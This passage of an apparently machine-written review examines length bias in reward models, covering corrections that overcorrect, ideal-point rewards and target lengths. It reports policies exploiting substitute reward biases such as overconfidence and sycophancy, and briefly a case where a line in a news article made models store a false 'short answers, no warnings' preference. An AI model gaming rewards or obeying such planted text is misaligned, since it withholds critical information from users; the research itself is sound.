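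These two bodies of evidence are compatible because they concern different effects. For the invented reader with the curve 10·ln(x) − x/30, padding always lowers an answer's value, while new information raises it until the answer reaches 300 words. Length affects value in both cases, so removing length from the reward is the wrong target for this reader.

A causal correction can even make overshooting possible. Suppose it works perfectly and removes any effect of length that doesn't come from content. It then removes the term for the burden of reading, −x/30, and leaves 10·ln(x), which never stops rising and is the curve of the hypothetical annotator who skims. As calculated earlier, a policy that starts at 150 words and trains on this reward ends up at about 506 words when β = 0.2.

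Reward models credit length far more than people's choices justify, and removing that credit has often helped, including in the human comparisons in *Loose lips sink ships*. But an improvement over a reward that strongly favours length doesn't show that the right reward ignores length. If the right reward peaked at some ideal length, we would expect much the same improvement whenever the uncorrected policy's answers were longer than that.

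### Corrections that go too far

As the previous section described, several recent reward models scored short wrong answers to maths problems above padded correct ones. Fein and colleagues call this overcorrection. Their standard is that padding a correct answer shouldn't make it lose to a wrong one, which is narrower than requiring indifference to length. A reader who dislikes padding can accept this standard, since a 477-word correct solution may be worse than a 171-word one and still better than a wrong answer.

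Their remedy changes the reward model's internal state h just before the final score. They average the states for padded correct answers, subtract the average for concise ones and scale the difference to length 1, which gives a direction p. They then replace h with

h − (p · h)p

which removes whatever lies along that direction. In the older DeBERTa model, the rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07 on a broader test set. In one of the recent models that penalised padding, it rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31. A single procedure can therefore reduce a liking for length in one model and a dislike in another. Average accuracy across the five models slipped from 70.1% to 69.3%.

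Bu and colleagues found that data balancing overcorrected for length in a trained policy. Its answers averaged 125 tokens, down from 198 before reinforcement learning. With GPT-4o as the judge, they won 25% of comparisons with an uncorrected policy's answers and lost 45%.

A correction can look successful on average while making things worse for each prompt. Lamparth and colleagues tested both local calibration and the method from Fein and colleagues on the same five reward models. For each prompt, a small language model generated 64 answers and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. The prompts were general instructions from AlpacaEval and school maths problems from GSM8K.

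| Average over five reward models | Uncorrected | Local calibration | Removing a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with length across all AlpacaEval prompts, ignoring sign | 0.316 | 0.037 | Not reported |
| Correlation within each AlpacaEval prompt, ignoring sign | 0.103 | 0.116 | 0.035 |
| Correlation within each GSM8K prompt, ignoring sign | 0.076 | 0.096 | 0.007 |
| Accuracy of the chosen GSM8K answers | 62.1% | 61.2% | 62.8% |

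Calibration nearly eliminated the overall correlation, but within each AlpacaEval prompt all four recent models then favoured shorter answers, though three had previously favoured longer ones. The invented example from the previous section shows how this can happen. Answers of 50 and 100 words to one prompt scored 1 and 0.5, and answers of 400 and 450 words to another scored 4 and 3.5. A straight line fitted to all four points rises by 0.82 points per 100 words. Subtracting it increases the shorter answer's lead on each prompt from 0.5 points to 0.91. Best-of-n selection compares only answers to the same prompt, so the correction here nearly doubles an existing preference for brevity.

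The comparison isn't independent, since Fein and Lamparth led both papers and the winning method is theirs. They ran local calibration at its default strength. Its effect on quality was mixed. On AlpacaEval, length-adjusted win rates fell slightly for two reward models, rose slightly for two and stayed level for the fifth.

### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

The most worrying result in *Reward Bias Substitution* comes from a length penalty that successfully shortened answers. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores several answers to each prompt and favours those above the group's average. They subtracted λ points per 100 tokens from a recent reward model's score, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. They trained four policies at each setting, each for 600 steps.

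They then tested the policies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and TriviaQA, a quiz with free-form answers. On TriviaQA, each policy also output an estimate of how likely its answer was to be correct.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
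| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

Calibration error measures the typical gap between stated confidence and accuracy. Confidence also became less informative, as the chance that a correct answer came with higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% without the penalty to 65% at λ = 8. The penalty probably caused these changes, since training without it left accuracy and confidence almost unchanged. The effect at λ = 4 was too small to establish with four runs, and the 95% interval for quiz accuracy at λ = 8 is wide, from 29% to 52%.

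Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as *reward bias substitution*, in which removing the reward for one unwanted attribute leads the policy to exploit another. Uncertain models tend to write more because they hedge, but reward models tend to score confident answers higher. A length penalty gives the policy a second reason to drop the hedges.

This explanation is plausible, but the numbers only partly support it. Confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 percentage points without the penalty and by 43 at λ = 8. Lower accuracy accounts for 15 of the 19 added points, and higher confidence for only 4. The researchers didn't directly test whether the reward for confidence caused the change. The policy may instead have learned to skip useful working before it answered, which might hurt accuracy on free-form questions more than on multiple-choice ones. In either case, the penalty did harm that didn't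 show up in the length figures or the MMLU score.

The policy wasn't especially wordy to begin with, either. At λ = 8 its answers were shorter than before training, and nobody asked readers which length they preferred. The experiment therefore shows that a length penalty can damage other qualities, but it doesn't show how long the answers should have been.

A penalty on length could affect the confidence of answers and also favour those that tell users they were right. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after adjustment for the model and the prompt. In the GRPO experiment, however, the policies gave in to pushback from users about as often with the penalty as without it.

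### Why a fixed test set can't certify a correction

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections for length and other biases. They counted a correction as successful if the trained policy's true quality improved and no other unwanted attribute changed, and they found none with enough evidence to establish this. In five cases, quality fell in at least one setting, and two of those verdicts rest on the reviewers' own retests. Twelve other papers reported better policies but didn't measure the other attributes that mattered, and the remaining 13 didn't isolate the effect on a policy's quality.

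The standard is strict because it counts any change in another unwanted attribute against a method, even a reduction, so a method that fails it may still be a clear improvement. The finding is that the evidence is missing, which does not mean the 30 corrections failed.

More thorough testing on the usual fixed datasets wouldn't supply that evidence. Lamparth and colleagues prove this with a simple construction. Each answer has a length, a confidence and a quality, measured in standard deviations from the average. The reward model adds the three together, although only quality matters, and the correction removes length from the sum. In the test data, the three attributes are unrelated. Among the starting policy's answers, length and quality have a correlation of c. Removing the reward for length then changes the trained policy's average quality by

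−c/β

The correction lowers quality if longer answers tend to be better (c is positive), because rewarding length had also been selecting good answers, and raises quality if longer answers tend to be worse. The test data are the same in both cases, so any score developers calculate from them is the same too, even if they know the true quality of every test answer.

An ideal length produces the same problem. Suppose the reward model in the invented example has learned the straight line x/60, and a correction removes it completely. The developers apply the corrected reward to two starting policies, which average 150 and 450 words, each with a standard deviation of 60. With β = 0.4, the results are as follows.

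| Starting length (invented example) | Length without the correction | True value | Length with the correction | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 words | 300 words | −0.20 | 150 words | −1.45 |
| 450 words | 600 words | −5.20 | 450 words | −1.45 |

The correction harms the policy whose answers start at 150 words, because the biased reward would have lengthened them to the ideal, but it prevents a large loss for the policy that starts at 450. The developers could not determine which case they were in by testing the reward model on any fixed set of answers.

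Accuracy tests also don't measure the scale of the scores, although halving every score has the same effect on reinforcement learning as doubling β. Corrections often shrink the spread of scores, so a corrected policy may write shorter responses simply because training changed it less. When it is compared with an uncorrected policy at the same β, weaker training can look like a smaller bias.

The proof shows what can happen but not how often, and fixed tests do carry some information. Wen and colleagues, cited by Lamparth and colleagues, found that the accuracy of ten reward models on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results from best-of-n selection and 0.61 with results from reinforcement learning. The proof also relies on test answers that differ from the starting policy's. If the test answers come from that policy, developers can reweight them by exp(r/β) to estimate what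 training will do. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers the starting policy rarely writes, such as 900-word answers when its average is 150 words.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend running best-of-n selection or a short round of training with and without the correction, from at least two different starting policies, then measuring the quality, length, confidence and sycophancy of the resulting answers. For length, the quality measure matters most. A judge that favours long answers will score a successful correction as a drop in quality, and one that adjusts for length can't detect an ideal length. Readers would need to compare the corrected policy's answers with somewhat longer and shorter versions.

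## Reward models with an ideal point built in

A reward that is linear in length needs only one more term to have an ideal point. For an answer of x words, let

r(x) = c₁x − c₂x²

This score has the same two terms as the earlier regression for recovering an ideal point from choices. If c₁ and c₂ are both positive, the score peaks at c₁/(2c₂) words. The invented reader's choices give c₁ = 1/30 and c₂ = 1/18,000, which puts the peak at 300 words.

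Pairs from one side of the peak give the same ideal point if the percentages are exact, but they barely constrain it when the number of choices is limited. The table assumes 100 independent choices for each pair.

| Pairs compared (invented example) | Longer answer wins | Estimated ideal point | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 200 words; 400 and 500 words | 84%; 16% | 300 words | 265 to 335 words |
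| 100 and 200 words; 150 and 250 words | 84%; 75% | 300 words | About 230 words, with no upper limit |

With the second set of pairs, the fitted curve bends upwards by chance in about one study in 16. If the longer answer won 84% of the first comparisons and 87% of the second, for example, c₂ would be about −1/41,000 and the reward would rise faster and faster as answers got longer. For a policy that starts at an average of 150 words with a standard deviation of 60, the formula for the optimal policy would then have no finite solution for β below about 0.18. Developers can prevent this by requiring c₂ to be at least zero, but whenever the curve would otherwise bend upwards, this makes the fit a straight line.

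A full reward model also has to score content, so its total score would be q(prompt, answer) + c₁x − c₂x², where q is the output of a neural network. Because the network takes the whole answer as input, q can also depend on length. If q rises with length, the total peaks above c₁/(2c₂), and the two coefficients no longer give the ideal point. Developers can train the network so that q depends less on length, or find the peak by scoring versions of the same answer at several lengths.

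### Closeness to a learned ideal

PAL, a framework for learning from people with different tastes, applies the unfolding idea to whole responses. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, a different team from ODIN's, start with a pretrained model that turns a prompt and a response into a list of numbers. A small network f maps that list to a point in a new space. Each user has an ideal point a, which the same network maps into the space. The probability that the user prefers response y₁ to y₂ is

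h(‖f(y₂) − f(a)‖² − ‖f(y₁) − f(a)‖²)

where h is a rising function and the double bars denote distance. The response closer to the ideal is more likely to win.

Most users make too few comparisons for a model to learn a separate ideal point for each of them. PAL therefore learns K prototypes, p₁ to p_K, and makes each user's ideal point a weighted average:

a = w₁p₁ + … + w_Kp_K

The weights can't be negative and must sum to one. If length were the only dimension and the two prototypes were 200 and 600 words, the invented reader would have weights of 3/4 and 1/4. But no weights could produce an ideal of 100 or 900 words. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which applies to any user whose taste lies outside the range the prototypes span.

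Training adjusts f, the prototypes and every user's weights together. For a new user, developers keep f and the prototypes fixed and fit only that user's weights.

In Model A, the first version, a user's ideal point stays the same for every prompt, even though f takes both the prompt and the response as input. In Model B, each prototype is a function that turns the prompt into an ideal point, so a user can want different things for different prompts. Model B scores a response by its inner product with the ideal point, multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results.

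| Test of PAL | Compared with | Accuracy of that model | Accuracy of PAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image choices with artificial colour tastes | One reward for everybody | 75.4% | 95.2% |
| Reddit summaries, users seen in training | A personalised model with 6 billion parameters | 61.7% | 59.7% |
| Reddit summaries, new users | The same model | 60.7% | 59.5% |
| Real image choices, original test set | PickScore, a fine-tuned image model | 71.9% | 71.1% |
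| Real image choices, newer test set without overlap | PickScore | 68.0% | 70.0% |

PAL came close to or beat much larger models with little compute. The version for summaries had 594,000 trainable parameters on top of a text model with about 105 million. All the experiments could run on a single consumer graphics card.

The results are weaker evidence for ideal points. PAL's largest gain was on data in which the researchers had created two groups with different colour tastes. A model could represent those groups by giving each one its own direction of preference, with no peak in either. On real summaries, going from one prototype to five raised accuracy only from 59.3% to 59.7%, and ten gave 59.5%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the data, because annotators who follow a strict rubric tend to agree. In the training set of image choices, different users agreed on 94.4% of the 12,487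 pairs that more than one of them had judged. Such agreement could explain why extra prototypes helped so little. However, the table doesn't establish whether closeness to an ideal predicts choices better than a score that keeps rising, since PAL also differs in other ways from the models it is compared with.

### A learned ideal point is not an ideal length

PAL's score peaks where a response's position in the learned space matches the user's ideal. The network f determines how length affects that position, and it can map length to position in a way that leaves the score with no peak as length varies.

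In fact, Model A can reproduce any reward that has an upper limit, provided f is flexible enough. If R is that limit, let f(x) = √(R − r(x)) and put the ideal point at zero. The negative squared distance is then r(x) − R, which differs from the original reward only by a constant and so predicts the same choices. For example, take

f(x) = √((1,000 − x)/60)

Up to 1,000 words, closeness to zero on this scale equals the straight-line reward x/60, so even though the model has an ideal point, the policy from the earlier invented example still moves from 150 words to 450 at β = 0.2.

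The distance form may help when a network has to extrapolate. Suppose the training answers have at most 250 words and f is a straight line in length, f(x) = (x − 300)/√18,000. If the network continues that line, the score peaks at 300 words, even though no annotator saw an answer that long. An ordinary score that continued in a straight line from 250 words would keep rising. However, other combinations of f and the ideal point fit the same data equally well and put the peak elsewhere, so developers would rely on the network to learn the simplest combination.

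Model B needs an extra condition even to have a peak in the learned space. For a response at f and an ideal point at z,

‖f − z‖² = ‖f‖² + ‖z‖² − 2⟨f, z⟩

where ⟨f, z⟩ is the inner product. If both vectors always have length 1, the first two terms are constant, so a larger inner product means a smaller distance and the score is highest when f equals z. Chen and colleagues assume this normalisation. Without it, doubling f doubles the score, and a response can always do better by moving further in the direction of z. That is a dominance model, even if its developers call z an ideal point. The reward could still peak at some length, but only if f bends, as in any other neural reward model.

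Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, reimplemented Model B as a baseline for their own method. They define its reward as the plain dot product of the response's vector and the user's ideal point, which they say avoids "explicit distance calculations". They don't mention normalising the vectors. If their code doesn't normalise them either, their PAL results are not evidence about rewards with a peak.

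This PAL model predicted 56.7–60.6% of choices by users of Chatbot Arena, depending on the size of the language model, compared with 68.3–69.0% for an ordinary fine-tuned Bradley–Terry model. On PRISM, a dataset of conversations with people from many countries, the PAL model predicted 54.2–56.8% of choices and the Bradley–Terry model 61.7–64.3%. The comparison isn't a fair test of ideal points, because the Bradley–Terry model was trained on a larger, unfiltered dataset and its language model was fine-tuned, while the PAL model used a frozen language model and only two prototypes.

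### Learning what counts as close

A distance between answers also needs weights, since 100 extra words may matter more or less than one extra example. Xu and Davenport (2020), in *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons*, show how to learn the weights and the ideal point together when the attributes of each option are known. They write the squared distance from an option x to the ideal point u as

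(x − u)ᵀM(x − u)

where M is a table of weights with one row and one column per attribute. The entries on its diagonal set how much each attribute matters. The others let attributes interact, so that the best amount of one depends on another. Xu and Davenport give the example of a shopper who prefers one material in a $50 shoe but might prefer a different one at $200. For the invented reader who wants 50 more words for every additional example, the entry that links length and examples is −1/360.

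The difference between two squared distances is

xᵀMx − x′ᵀMx′ − 2(x − x′)ᵀMu

because the term that involves only u cancels. When length is the only attribute, M is the single number 1/s and this becomes the squared-term reward. Xu and Davenport's method first finds an M that agrees with as many of the choices as possible, then solves for u. They prove that, for a given M, choices can determine the ideal point only if every direction in the space affects preference. If a reader doesn't care about formality, no comparison can reveal an ideal level of formality, but then an error in it does no harm.

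The number of unknowns grows quickly with the number of attributes, d. M contains d(d + 1)/2 separate numbers and u contains d, which makes five in total for length and examples, but 501,500 for an embedding with 1,000 dimensions. Users who agree on what makes two answers similar can share the work of learning M. According to *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (Wang, So and Vinayak, 2024), K such users need roughly d + d²/K comparisons each. Adding users shrinks only the second term, so in 1,000 dimensions each user still has to make on the order of 1,000 comparisons.

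Each choice shows only which side of a boundary the ideal point is on, and enclosing a region in d dimensions takes at least d + 1 boundaries. With d comparisons or fewer, the ideal point could be arbitrarily far away in some direction. On a line, two choices are enough if one shows that the ideal point is above some midpoint and the other shows that it is below a higher one. This is the same requirement as having pairs on both sides of the peak.

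Wang and colleagues prove that if each user makes d or fewer comparisons between options in general position (with no special alignment among them), the data contain no information about M, even with infinitely many users who report exactly how much better one option is. For length alone, d is 1, and many combinations of ideal point and scale fit a single comparison equally well, as with the pairs described earlier that share one midpoint. Asking another reader adds an equation but also another unknown ideal point.

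The personalised data for language models fall far short of these numbers. In Ryan and colleagues' benchmark, the median user had seven pairs from Chatbot Arena or 22 from PRISM, while their PAL models worked in 3,072 or 4,096 dimensions. Only the prototypes make this problem manageable, because with two of them each user has just one free number to estimate. More prototypes can describe more tastes but require more comparisons from each new user, and in Chen and colleagues' simulations, learning separate tastes from too few comparisons per user could lower accuracy.

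Wang and colleagues offer another solution, for options that fall into groups that each vary in only a few directions. Their method uses comparisons within each group to learn how to measure distance along that group's directions, then combines the results across groups. So far they have tested it on synthetic data. Researchers can create such a group by rewriting one answer with different lengths and numbers of examples, which leaves five numbers to estimate instead of half a million.

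### Rewards that name a target length

Developers can choose an ideal length instead of estimating one, as Singhal and colleagues did in their length-only reward. A similar reward for the invented example is −|x − 300|/60, which has the same slope below 300 words as the straight-line reward x/60. As β falls, the policy's most likely length rises from 150 words to 300 at β = 0.4, then stays there because more words would lower the reward. With x/60, the most likely length would be 750 words at β = 0.1.

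If the developers choose the wrong target, the error is still limited. With a target of 500 words, the most likely answer is 500 words long and 2.2 points worse than the ideal.

For tasks with a checkable answer, a reward can combine correctness with a target L:

r = 1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0, minus α|x − L|

The constant α determines how many words away from the target length are as bad as a wrong answer. If α is 1/1,000, a correct answer that misses the target by more than 1,000 words scores below a wrong one that hits it. A target that is too low for a hard problem can therefore train the policy to give a wrong answer of the target length instead of a longer correct one.

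Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, don't always need a target length. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, used a reward based on relative length. They trained with GRPO, which learns only from differences between the answers to one problem. When they sampled eight answers to each of about 40,000 maths problems, only 46.9% of the problems had both correct and incorrect answers, so the model learned nothing from the rest. For the easiest problems, they therefore added a bonus that favours shorter answers over longer ones. They report more efficient reasoning with no loss in overall performance.

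This reward has no ideal length, since the shortest correct answer always scores highest. A best length could still emerge if the policy began to make mistakes when its working got too short. Longer working would then improve correctness but reduce the brevity bonus, producing a peak as described earlier. Explanations written for a reader lack that protection, because a check on the final answer wouldn't detect a missing explanation. The same bonus could therefore keep shortening answers long after readers wanted more.

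### Letting users state their ideal

A user can also supply the target through a setting for length or tone. The reward can then take the stated amount as θ and learn only how much a departure from it matters, which removes the need for hundreds of comparisons. Two people who send the same prompt can also get answers of different lengths. But people usually ask for "short" answers rather than 150 words, and they choose the setting before they know what they will ask.

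*Remembered as Brief* tested five models on 100 everyday questions about matters such as health, money and safety, changing only what the assistant remembered about the user. In one condition, the memory included the line "Prefers short, simple answers". The table shows how often an answer left out at least one item that could change the user's decision or protect them.

| Model | Without the preference | With the preference |
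|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% |

Between 78% and 96% of these incomplete answers did not indicate that anything was missing. A user who gets such an answer has no reason to change the setting. On 20 questions that depended on the user's own values, Gemini also picked an option without explaining the trade-off in 38% of answers, compared with at most 3% for any model without the preference.

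Short answers can still be safe. When asked where to put a generator, Gemini kept the warning about distance from the house in an answer of only 23 words. The study tested how finished models respond to a line of memory and didn't involve a reward with an ideal length, but it does show that a target for length can't specify which words to keep.

A reward could handle this by always scoring more critical information higher while giving length an ideal point. Suppose a user sets a target of 150 words, and a complete answer needs 170 because of a 20-word warning. With s = 18,000, the extra length lowers the score by only 20²/18,000, or about 0.02 points. Dropping the warning would raise the total score only if including it added less than that.

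*Remembered as Brief* tested two prompt-based remedies with users who were anxious, preferred brevity and had asked the model to keep things simple. The first was a one-line instruction not to omit important information and to mention any details left out. It mostly led the models to disclose the gaps. The share of Gemini's answers with an undisclosed gap fell from 54% to 5%, but the share missing a critical item fell only from 68% to 58%. The second remedy had the model list the essential points without seeing the user's profile and then write a simple answer. This restored more of the content in four of the five models.

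A setting could also record how burdensome a user finds reading, without fixing the number of words. The earlier formula gives the best length as k/c, where c is the burden of each word, and a request for brevity might double c. The original question would then get 150 words, but a question whose information is worth four times as much would still get 600. A fixed target would give both questions 150 words.

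A model can apply a preference that the user never chose. In *Remembered as Brief*, models summarised a news article that contained one visible line addressed to AI assistants. Two of the models recorded, every time, that the user preferred very short answers without warnings. Their later answers missed a critical item in 93% and 84% of cases. Users therefore need to see their stored ideals so that they can correct them.

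### What a built-in peak costs

Adding parameters for an ideal point is usually easier than collecting comparisons that can determine their values, especially when the ideal length varies by prompt. A squared term adds one coefficient, and PAL's 594,000 parameters are few beside those of a large language model.

Prompts cause the same difficulty that users do in Wang and colleagues' proof. If every prompt has its own ideal length and appears in only one comparison, each comparison adds an unknown, and the data can't determine how sharply preference falls as length moves away from the ideal. Developers have to assume that similar prompts have similar ideal lengths, as PAL's Model B does in its learned space. The adaptive length correction described earlier relies on a similar assumption when it learns a weight for length from the prompt. If two prompts look alike but need different lengths,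 the model will apply a compromise to both.

A built-in peak is also wrong when the preference has no peak. As shown earlier, a quadratic fitted to a value that rises like ln(x) will peak even though the reader's preference keeps rising. A policy trained on this reward would stop adding words while the reader still wanted more. The mistake would be worse for an attribute such as the share of true claims, because a reward that peaked at 90% would penalise a policy for removing its last errors. Developers should leave out the squared term where they have good reason to expect a monotone preference.

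When designers don't know whether preference falls beyond a certain length, a plateau is a cautious alternative to a peak. The reward min(x, 300)/60 rises to 300 words and then stays level, so adding more words doesn't increase it. For a policy that starts at an average of 150 words with a standard deviation of 60, the average length never exceeds about 319 words, however small β is, because the KL penalty favours the shortest answers among those that earn the full reward. At that limit, the invented reader's true value is −0.04, close to the best possible. A plateau also avoids penalising a long answer whose better content justifies its length. But it can't shorten answers that are already too long. A policy that starts at an average of 450 words would stay there, whereas a reward that peaks at 300 would make its answers shorter.
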